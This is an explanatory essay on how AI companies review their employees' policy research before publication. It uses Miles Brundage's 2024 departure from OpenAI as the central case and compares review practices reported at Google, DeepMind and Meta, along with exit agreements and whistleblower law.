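# Publication limits on policy research inside AI companies as a reason to leave

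## Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. They also employ people to do in-house policy research, which studies how governments and companies should govern those models and how the models affect society, including the economy. The work attracts researchers because they see the technology early and can talk to the people who make decisions about it. The drawback is publication review, in which the company checks a manuscript before release and can approve it, require changes, delay it or refuse it. Few researchers object to review that protects trade secrets and security. The dispute is over messaging limits, meaning pressure to fit research to the company's public position.

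Miles Brundage worked under publication review at OpenAI for six years. When he resigned in October 2024, he named limits on publishing among his reasons and added that the public is right to question policy ideas from industry.

IFP's *Miles Brundage*, a profile at the think tank where he is now a fellow, lists a doctorate from Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. His employers before OpenAI, according to the profile, include Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the energy research agency of the US Department of Energy. He joined OpenAI in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Miles Brundage exits OpenAI to focus on independent research*. He started as a research scientist on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and finished as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly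 as an autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. By readiness, Brundage meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely and for the general benefit.

The main source for Brundage's reasons is his essay *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, which he published on Substack on 23 October 2024, two days before his last day. He credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts look for flaws in a model. They also drove the first several system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, and wrote papers on regulation, AI agents and computing hardware. The job therefore combined advice and product work with publication, and a strict review process can stop the papers without affecting the advice.

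### What he wrote

In the essay, Brundage discusses publication limits as part of the opportunity cost of staying. He had no time for topics he thought important, and he expected his work on some of them to have more effect outside OpenAI. OpenAI had grown so prominent, and its outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He wrote that some constraints were reasonable, "but for me the constraints have become too much."

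The phrase about angles could refer to reviewers inside the company, each with a different interest to protect, or to journalists, legislators and rivals, who treat any paper with OpenAI's name on it as a statement of company policy. His next sentence is about OpenAI's "stance on publication review", which favours the first reading. The two are probably connected, though, since a company whose papers make news has a reason to add reviewers. Either way, he is mostly complaining about how many topics he could publish on. He comes closest to complaining about content much later in the essay, where he says that his angle on his topics, and how quickly he will share findings, will be "quite different from what's possible in industry", but he does not explain what angle industry rules out.

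Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had got into his analysis despite his efforts. He also said that readers can trust a sound finding less because of who employs its author. He thought that AI capabilities were improving very fast and that policymakers needed to act sooner, and it bothered him that people often dismiss this as hype when someone in industry says it.

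Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. As senior adviser to the executives and the board, he had already told them "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He expected to be more effective outside the company at helping the world get ready for AGI, which in his view includes regulating OpenAI itself. He thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready, and he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find that controversial.

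However, Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies, so he was objecting in part to rules he had helped make. He could not say which of his reasons for leaving mattered most, only that each played some role. When asked whether people should work at OpenAI, he still said that in many or most cases they should.

### What the press added

Several reporters overstated what Brundage wrote in his essay. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage's words "have become" suggest that matters got worse for him, but the problem he described was difficulty covering all his topics. Rafieyan, in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, reported disagreements over which research the company allowed him to publish.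 Brundage had written only that he did not always agree with OpenAI's stance on review, which could refer equally to the general rules or to one of his manuscripts. He does not name a paper that OpenAI blocked, describe a statement it forbade, or say that anyone told him what to conclude.

Rafieyan also quoted, as a common feeling inside OpenAI, the idea that "speaking up has big costs". The words come from Brundage's farewell message to staff, which the newsletter Obsolete reprinted in full in *End of an Era*. Brundage was describing an assumption he heard behind colleagues' kind remarks, and he immediately rejected it, saying that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. For claims about self-censorship, meaning dropping or softening work in advance because the author expects trouble, the message is fair evidence that some of his colleagues were afraid to speak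 up. It is also evidence that a well-placed insider thought they overestimated the danger, although he was talking about internal debate and had more standing than most of them.

Another error concerns the closure of his team. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* says he voiced serious concerns about the closure, based on his remark that nobody is ready for AGI. In the essay, he makes that remark in answer to a different question and reports the closure without complaint.

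Some commentators suggested motives that Brundage had not mentioned. Meyer noted that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring senior political figures above or beside him, and guessed that losing his economics unit to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. Obsolete pointed to OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company. Both guesses are plausible, but neither has direct evidence behind it. Brundage could have resented both slow review and his narrower job.

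### How much weight the essay can bear

Brundage thanks twenty-nine people for input on earlier versions of the essay, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Jason Kwon, another senior executive; Pamela Mishkin, who led the economics unit; and academics and others from outside the company. He states that the views are his own, and there is no sign that anyone asked for a change. But the people whose review process he criticised read the criticism before the public did. He was still an employee when he published the essay, and OpenAI had offered to support his next venture.

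Someone in Brundage's position would probably not name a blocked paper even if he had one, so the absence of an example is weak evidence that OpenAI never blocked any. What he did include deserves more trust. He told OpenAI's chief executive, in effect, that review had become too much for him, and he kept the sentence. OpenAI did not contest it in its statement to CNBC, which NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* reproduces. The spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision to pursue policy research outside industry.

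Brundage may have had another reason for restraint. Obsolete suggested that when a departing safety researcher attacks the company in public, he puts pressure on it but also deters the careful people he would like to replace him. Brundage did stress that, with so little regulation, much depends on the people who work at these companies. But he also had an interest in arguing strongly for independence, because he was looking for co-founders for an independent nonprofit and a strong case helped him find them.

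### The end of his team, and OpenAI's offer

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. The economics unit went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage was handing some projects to the Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was then building. He does not say whether OpenAI decided to close the AGI Readiness team before or after he decided to leave. OpenAI later disbanded Mission Alignment too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

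Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, has since testified about its end. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony. The team had worked on the risks of AGI and worried especially about a few companies holding a disproportionate share of AI capability. Managers gave its members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do. She was one side's witness, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman, but a verdict on Musk's claims does not settle whether she was right about the team. Her account agrees with Brundage's on the offer of other jobs. It also adds a motive unrelated to publication review, because policy researchers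 can lose the place where they do their work even if nobody stops a paper.

OpenAI offered Brundage's new effort funding, credits for using its models, and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review publications in return. Brundage said he appreciated this but had not decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it. The offer would have solved his problem if publication review had been his only concern, so his hesitation makes sense only if the bias and the credibility discount were also reasons in their own right. Both can affect a researcher who works outside a company but takes its money.

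### The argument in steps

Brundage never set his reasons out as a formal argument. Reconstructed from the essay, it has five premises:

1. Publication review inside a frontier developer prevents or slows some important policy research.
2. Readers discount policy claims made by a developer's employees, and have some reason to.
3. After a while, further advice from the same person to the same executives achieves less.
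4. A researcher who leaves loses little information that the work really needs.
5. The constraints outside, from funders, host institutions and terms of access, are lighter than those inside.

Brundage concluded that some policy research does more good when people do it outside the company. He thought this was true more often of policy research than of safety and security work, and he still wanted people inside OpenAI to push for good policy positions. He does not explain the difference between the fields. A likely reason is that safety researchers often need the models and computing power that only a developer has, while policy researchers need readers to trust them when they recommend rules for their own employer.

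The premises about review, distrust and stale advice describe drawbacks of staying, and the argument might need only one of them. But it needs both the premise about information and the one about outside constraints, because a researcher gains nothing by leaving if they can no longer see what matters or if someone else censors their work.

The best test of OpenAI's review process would be a set of manuscripts with records of what researchers submitted, what OpenAI changed and how long it took. Without that, accounts from other researchers help. Tom Cunningham, an economist in the unit that Brundage had handed over, left after growing frustrated with limits on publishing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays reporting by WIRED. It also reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and work as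 a "de facto advocacy arm". His charge is more serious than Brundage's because it concerns messaging. Most of the support for it comes from WIRED's four unnamed sources, and OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Distrust is easier to measure, because an experimenter can show readers the same finding under different affiliations and compare how much they believe it. Testing whether the distrust is deserved would require comparing company and independent research on the same question. Brundage predicted that even after he left, some would find him too sympathetic to industry because of his years in it.

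The premise about advice is the most personal of the five. It could be a reason to leave for someone six years in, but not for a newcomer. Testing it would require knowing what OpenAI's executives did with Brundage's advice, which outsiders rarely see. A commentator quoted by Obsolete drew a harsher inference, that Brundage stopped because nobody was listening. If that is right, his advice had little effect from the start rather than losing value over time, and the lesson would be more about OpenAI's leadership than about length of service.

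Brundage's essay gives evidence both for and against the premise that outsiders have enough information for policy work. He saw no large gap between what existed in the labs and what the public could use, and he thought public facts were enough to justify a sense of urgency. But he also reports that people inside the companies had understood for some time that models perform better when they get more computing power at the time of use, while public analysis of the policy implications had only just begun. Outsiders miss this kind of information, so the premise looks safer for arguments about urgency than for research on the governance of computing power. It would be weaker for every topic if developers kept their best models private for longer. Comparing the dates of internal use and public release would show whether they do.

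The evidence on outside constraints is what people publish after they leave, how soon they publish it, and what terms their funders set. Brundage soon criticised OpenAI by name. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he accused it of "rewriting" the history of how it had released GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It is hard to imagine an employee doing so in public. But much policy research, unlike a complaint of that kind, needs data, funding and help from the company. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) covered the launch of the nonprofit he later founded. It promotes outside audits of the leading developers, which auditors cannot carry out without access. Eighteen months after he resigned, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the institute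 in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, including how to stay close to industry while remaining independent of it.

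## How companies review research before publication

Brundage objected to OpenAI's publication review without describing it, and little about it is public. Outsiders know more about review at Google and Meta, because reporters, lawyers and senators have obtained internal messages from both companies and heard from named employees. The two companies reviewed research differently, and their cases together cover most of what can happen to a manuscript.

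### From draft to decision

A manuscript usually goes first to the author's manager, who judges whether the work is sound and whether the company wants its name on it. Security staff may object that a passage would help someone misuse a model or get around its safeguards. Product and research leads look for trade secrets, since a technique cannot be made secret again once a rival has read about it. Lawyers look for personal data, breaches of contract and statements that an opponent could use in court. Communications staff consider how the press might cover the paper, and policy staff check it against what the company is telling legislators.

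Reviewers ask for changes ranging from softening an adjective to cutting a whole section, and sometimes the paper is published without the company's name. Delay harms policy research more than most other kinds, because a paper on a bill is nearly useless once the legislature has voted. If a review takes four months and the vote happens in that time, the reviewer has in effect rejected the paper without having to give a reason.

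Policy papers also give reviewers more to object to. A paper on chip design may satisfy everyone once the secrets are removed, but a paper that recommends licences for frontier developers bears on the company's own interests. If the policy team objects that the paper differs from the company's position in Washington, that is almost by definition a messaging limit, and the author cannot resolve it by removing confidential details.

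Review can become slow and restrictive even if nobody wants to suppress anything. Suppose each reviewer, in good faith, objects to one manuscript in ten, independently of the others. About 73% of manuscripts would pass at the first attempt with three reviewers, but only about 43% with eight. Each objection leads to a revision, which the other reviewers may want to see again, so the paper has to wait for the slowest of them. As a company becomes better known, bad press can hurt more of its departments, so more of them ask to read drafts. Reviewers also have more reason to object than to approve, because colleagues remember who approved a paper that turned up in a lawsuit, and hardly anyone notices when a useful paper goes unpublished. This would be enough to explain Brundage's complaint that he could not publish on all his topics.

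Authors learn what reviewers object to and plan around it. They may drop a comparison with a rival, or decide a topic is not worth six months of emails with reviewers. This self-censorship leaves no rejected drafts, so a company could truthfully say it approves nearly everything its researchers submit. Authors may also give up more than reviewers would have asked for. If Brundage was right that people overestimate the consequences of raising a concern, and if the same is true of submitting papers, some authors have abandoned work that reviewers would have approved.

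### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's main public commitment on publishing is its 2018 Charter. In it, the company said that it was publishing most of its AI research, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, and that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important. Under that plan, policy researchers should have published more as technical researchers published less. However, the Charter contains no review procedure, such as a deadline for reviewers or a list of grounds for refusing a policy paper, and it does not entitle employees to contradict the company in print.

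Brundage helped to draft several versions of OpenAI's written rules, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any of them. Outsiders therefore do not know who has the final say, whether an author can appeal, or whether reputation is a ground for refusal. They also cannot compare the versions to see whether OpenAI tightened its rules or had more people apply the same ones.

Executives can also react to research outside any formal process. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Brundage was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research. In 2023 Altman reprimanded Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member and Georgetown University researcher, over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI had no right to review a Georgetown paper, and this one was already out. But once the story became public, OpenAI's employees knew how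 their chief executive had reacted to published criticism, and some may have written more cautiously as a result. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises later reports about OpenAI's economists, which concern in-house work more directly.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

The fullest account of a company's review process is Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which draws on internal webpages, correspondence, a draft and interviews with staff. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, it added a review for "sensitive topics" and asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing them. The dozens of listed topics included face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in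 Google's own services.

Google explained internally that projects which seem harmless can raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. It therefore acknowledged reputation, as well as the law, as a reason for review. Because the consultation came before the research, Google could discourage a project before anyone had written a paper.

One paper that Reuters described studied recommendation systems, the software that chooses what users see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding real challenges. A draft raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.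 They also removed every reference to Google products. The paper appeared without credit to the Google researchers, and Reuters could not establish why. Reporters saw the draft and had the correspondence read to them, so the evidence for the edits is good. It is less clear how much of the new wording the manager wanted and how much the authors volunteered.

The evidence on a second paper is weaker because it comes from a single unnamed source, who said that reviewers had asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate. The authors still wrote that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could tell that Google Translate made errors.

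A third paper showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it, according to internal correspondence. A person familiar with the matter said that a draft had explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or breach European privacy law, and that the authors removed this explanation after review. A lawyer could reasonably ask for that cut, because a rights holder could quote Google's own scientists against the company. Google then published the paper with its technical finding intact, but without the passage legislators would most have wanted to read, and a policy researcher's whole paper may consist of such passages.

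Four Google researchers told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's harms. One of them, senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said on the record that if Google stopped researchers from publishing appropriate work for reasons inconsistent with good peer review, it had a serious censorship problem.

Mitchell had run Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, who left that December in a dispute over a paper. The paper, which Gebru and others at Google had written with outside academics, covered the risks of large language models, including harm to marginalised groups. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation and moved up its date. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing work under way to address them. A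 journal referee could fairly have made the same criticism, but would normally ask for the missing discussion instead of forbidding publication. The paper came out in March 2021 because its academic co-authors did not need Google's permission.

Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics round, and Google declined to comment on the story. Dean had said earlier that month that Google supported scholarship on AI ethics and was improving its review, because too many checks could become cumbersome. He also said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. That count makes it clear that Google was not shutting the field down, but it doesn't show what reviewers had removed from the papers.

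### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind restricted papers mainly to protect its lead over competitors. Google had developed the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its own models (Márquez, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper relied on seven unnamed current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

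An embargo on a technique is a fairly clear case of protecting trade secrets, since it has an end date and applies whether or not the result makes the company look good. But according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. A rival can copy little from the news that a Google model did badly on a test, so protecting trade secrets does not justify withholding those papers. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which Google might have gained from publishing, so DeepMind was not simply hiding bad news about itself. It may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor, which would still be a concern about reputation rather than secrets.

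DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research ecosystem. Nolan reviewed the rules again in August 2026 and reported that they had not been relaxed. Such restrictions also seem to have spread. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies keeping research private that they might once have shared.

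Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, told Nolan that the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to researchers. By its count, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of publication rules, because rivals were offering very large sums over the same period. The five current and former employees who explained the departures to Nolan talked about money, morale and Google's position in the AI race. Zeki also leaves out non-technical staff, so its figures are a poor guide to what policy researchers do.

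### Meta's research on virtual reality

Former researchers at Meta say the company controlled research from the choice of questions onward. Jason Sattizahn, who worked there from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage, who worked there from 2019 to 2023, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 how Meta had handled research on its virtual-reality headsets. Much of this was internal product research, and "publishing" a report often meant circulating it among colleagues. A company that controls research at that stage may never need to refuse a paper.

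Two former Meta researchers testified that the company tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, went to Congress in 2021 with evidence that its products harmed teenagers. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) says that researchers on sensitive subjects then had to send their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer for approval. It also says that Meta restricted their questions and methods, halted studies, softened or erased findings, and limited who inside the company could see them. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the whistleblowers believed that the legal team was trying to "establish plausible deniability".

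Cayce Savage led research at Meta on young people's safety in virtual reality. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she says that her assigned lawyer told her which research she could do and checked that her reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public. She says she could not tell senators what percentage of children came to harm in virtual reality because Meta had not let her find out. She also says that scrutiny grew so quickly that, a year later, she could not have published her reports from the first half of 2022.

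In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44% of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to physical sexual advances. He says Meta told him to present this as a problem across the industry, and later cut questions about psychological harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to know. In Germany, his team learned that people using the headsets had demanded sex acts and nude photographs from children, and he says Meta ordered him to erase the evidence.

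Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues since early 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On the erased evidence, she said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Meta also denied that its lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited results.

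Sattizahn (2025) answered these points in writing for the senators in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. He says that the team interviewed the child's mother with her consent and collected nothing that could identify the child, so the privacy rules did not apply. If he is right, Meta's legal justification is invalid, but an outsider cannot check the recording if Meta erased it. He adds that the whistleblowers did many of the 180 studies themselves, and that Meta's lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Savage (2025) also told the senators that Meta's replies were untrue, in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*.

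The evidence about Meta is stronger than the evidence about DeepMind. Two witnesses testified under their own names, and Sattizahn says that six researchers made sworn declarations and handed over thousands of pages of documents. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the hearing that some of those documents described a "social issues protocol", which restricted research on harms such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying by classing them as sensitive. His remarks are in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). Sattizahn may have a grievance, since Senator Charles Grassley said that Meta fired him six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy law. Savage's account makes it harder to attribute the whole story to that grievance, but the two came forward together, which makes their agreement less independent.

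### Project Mercury

The second Meta case is Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen measured what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that lawyers for US school districts quoted in a court filing. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes the filing. The lawyers allege that Meta published nothing, called off further work, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

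Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) reports that another allegedly asked whether silence would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew.

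Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He argued that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this was not evidence of Facebook's actual effect. The researchers had started with a pilot to see whether their design could overcome such expectations. "Unfortunately, they did not," Stone wrote of these efforts, in a post that Legal Reader quotes.

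The methodological worry is real, because people know when they have given up Facebook for a week, and even a randomly chosen comparison group would not remove the effect of their expectations. But Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about this. The evidence for whether it stopped for the reason Stone gives is in internal messages that the public has seen only in the plaintiffs' extracts. Meta asked the court to strike the documents, and Stone said that the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

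IBTimes UK reported that no trial had tested the claim as of July 2026. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), four states took Meta to trial in a related case that August, and in the second week the company agreed to a proposed $17 billion settlement while denying the allegations. The settlement would give an independent auditor wide access to information and forbid Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features. The terms NPR lists do not include any right for Meta's researchers to publish.

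### Legitimate grounds and messaging limits

Companies have good reasons to review research before publication. A paper can reveal a way around a model's safeguards, expose users' data or disclose a technique that was expensive to develop. Journal referees are unlikely to notice these problems because they do not know which details are secret. Colleagues also catch mistakes, and readers may treat an employee's paper as the company's view even if it carries a disclaimer. Privacy law can require a company to delete recordings that a researcher would like to keep.

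An outsider can tell these grounds from messaging limits by asking whether the reviewer would have objected to the opposite finding. A security reviewer who cuts instructions for an attack would also cut them from a paper that made the company look good. DeepMind's embargo on techniques passes this test, but its reported refusal to release unfavourable comparisons does not. The Google manager's request for a positive tone also fails, because a manager would not ask for a favourable paper to be more negative.

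Legitimate objections also tend to be narrow. The reviewer identifies a passage and the harm it could do, and the author can resolve the objection by removing the passage or waiting until a set date. If a company rejects a whole paper over one secret figure, or delays it with no end date, it probably has reasons it hasn't stated. Some outside evaluators agree on redaction terms with a company in advance, so the company has to state its grounds before it sees the results.

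Objections about accuracy are harder to judge, because the reviewer may be right. Dean's criticism of Gebru's paper and Stone's criticism of the Mercury pilot are ordinary scientific points. The important question is whether the company is as strict with results it likes. Meta might have dropped the pilot for the same weakness even if people who gave up Facebook had felt no better, but nobody outside the company can know.

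All of these tests require the draft and the objection as well as the published paper. Reuters had access to parts of the draft and the objection for the study of recommendation systems, so that case is more convincing than the others at Google. Someone with only the published version could not have guessed that an earlier draft discussed polarisation.

### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

Researchers who resign no longer need the company's approval for new papers, but they usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, so they still cannot publish trade secrets or internal data. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also included a non-disparagement clause that indefinitely barred former employees from criticising the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the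 clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Brundage resigned five months later. Dropping the clause made it safer to criticise OpenAI after leaving, but it did not change how the company reviewed current employees' papers.

Whistleblower laws protect reports of danger or wrongdoing, usually to an authority. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from blocking or punishing such reports by employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion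 of damage, in a single incident. It protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not those who go to a journal or newspaper.

These whistleblower protections do not cover an ordinary policy paper. An economist who finds that AI is reducing wages for junior staff has no breach of SB 53 or catastrophic risk to report, and is probably not a covered employee. A safety researcher with evidence of catastrophic risk is protected for taking it to the attorney general but not for publishing it. At the hearing on Meta, Grassley said he had written to OpenAI in 2024 about attempts to silence whistleblowers and had since introduced a bipartisan bill to protect them across the AI industry, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Like SB 53, the bill would protect people who report dangers or violations,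 so it would not help an author who disagrees with a reviewer about a policy recommendation.

Employees have no general right to publish research that their company has refused to release. A company that pays for research normally owns it and may keep it private, and the US Constitution's protection of free speech restricts the government, not private employers. An employee who wants to publish a policy paper that a reviewer has refused needs a contract that allows it. Without one, the remaining option is to resign and rewrite the paper from public information.

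## What OpenAI published and what it is said to have held back

While Brundage worked at OpenAI, the company published several papers that called for outside checks on frontier developers, so its reviewers did approve policy research that could cost it money or embarrass it. Most of the evidence that OpenAI also held work back comes from two WIRED reports, one about a paper on the stages of AI progress, which Brundage's team was probably helping to write when he resigned, and one about the economists who moved from his team to Ronnie Chatterji's.

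### Four policy papers from Brundage's years

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed the problem that developers had adopted ethics principles outsiders could not check. Ten of its 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The group argued that air passengers trust aircraft makers because of the laws, norms and institutions behind airline safety, and that publicity campaigns have little to do with it. The group recommended that developers run red teaming exercises, reward outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, and share information about incidents. It also recommended that governments pay for computing power for academics to verify industry claims.

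Some of this would have been uncomfortable for OpenAI, since an incident report or an academic's failed replication can embarrass a company. But the wording was cautious. The authors asked only for a task force to research how to conduct and fund outside audits. They asked developers to pilot the rewards for finding flaws, and "one or more" labs to measure in detail how much computing power a single project used. They conceded in a footnote that verification would not be enough, and that governments and standards bodies also had to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

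*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, went further by proposing that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on their work, and give a regulator power to enforce the rules, possibly by issuing licences. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The authors included Brundage and others from OpenAI, as well as employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The proposed rules would be a real burden on developers, but Altman had told a US Senate hearing two months earlier that he favoured licensing, so the OpenAI authors were not contradicting their chief executive. Critics of licensing also argue that it protects large companies, which can afford to comply, from smaller ones that cannot.

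*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues including Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Pamela Mishkin, defines AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. It recommends checking that an agent suits its task, restricting what it can do, and giving it safe default behaviour. It also recommends that people be able to read an agent's reasoning, monitor it automatically, trace its actions to someone responsible, and interrupt it. For each practice, it lists questions that would need answers before the practice could become a rule. The paper also announced OpenAI grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents. OpenAI was not yet selling agents on any scale, so the practices placed little burden on it at the time.

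*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, explained why governments might regulate AI through its hardware. Brundage, a co-author, later quoted its argument that computing power "is detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. A government can therefore find out who has large amounts of it, steer some towards particular uses, and deny it to developers who break the rules. The paper also warned that careless versions of these policies could invade privacy or concentrate power. Such rules would have applied to OpenAI, one of the heaviest users of this hardware, but also to its rivals.

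All four papers propose obligations for developers as a group. A rule that binds every developer hurts OpenAI less than criticism of OpenAI does, and may help it if competitors find the rule harder to follow. None of the papers opposed a position that OpenAI was defending in a legislature at the time. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A paper by OpenAI researchers supporting that bill would have been a much harder test for the company's reviewers. No such paper seems to have appeared, though perhaps nobody wrote one.

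All of these papers except the one on agents also had outside co-authors. If OpenAI had refused permission, its employees could have removed their names and the outside co-authors could have published anyway, as Timnit Gebru's academic co-authors did with the Google paper. That gives a company a reason to approve a joint paper and negotiate over its wording, but the same reason doesn't apply to a paper written only by employees.

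### The missing paper on levels of AI

In his resignation essay, Brundage mentioned an unfinished paper about OpenAI's "levels of AI" framework. His team had been developing the framework because he thought the term AGI suggested a single threshold rather than a series of steps. He hoped that "OpenAI and I will be able to publish a related paper before long," but OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

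WIRED reported in June 2025 on an unreleased OpenAI paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which is probably the same project. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, one difficulty was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. The contract let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to its later technology after declaring that it had reached AGI. A paper that divided progress into definite stages could have made that declaration harder to defend. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt at terminology and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

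This is the closest thing to a named example of a policy paper that OpenAI held back, and it has little to do with whether the paper made AI look good or bad. If the sources are right, OpenAI kept its definition of AGI vague partly because vagueness was useful in a negotiation. Protecting a trade secret or preventing misuse would not explain that. A lawyer in the middle of a negotiation could reasonably worry about a published definition, but the public had a strong interest in how OpenAI defined AGI because the company's mission and its largest contract both depended on the term.

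The sources may not have known every reason for the delay, and the paper's framework for classifying AI may have failed to convince the people asked to approve it. The paper also lost its most senior advocate when Brundage left. He does not complain about the paper in his essay, and he hoped it would appear soon, which suggests that he did not think OpenAI had rejected it by October 2024.

### Altman's complaint about Helen Toner

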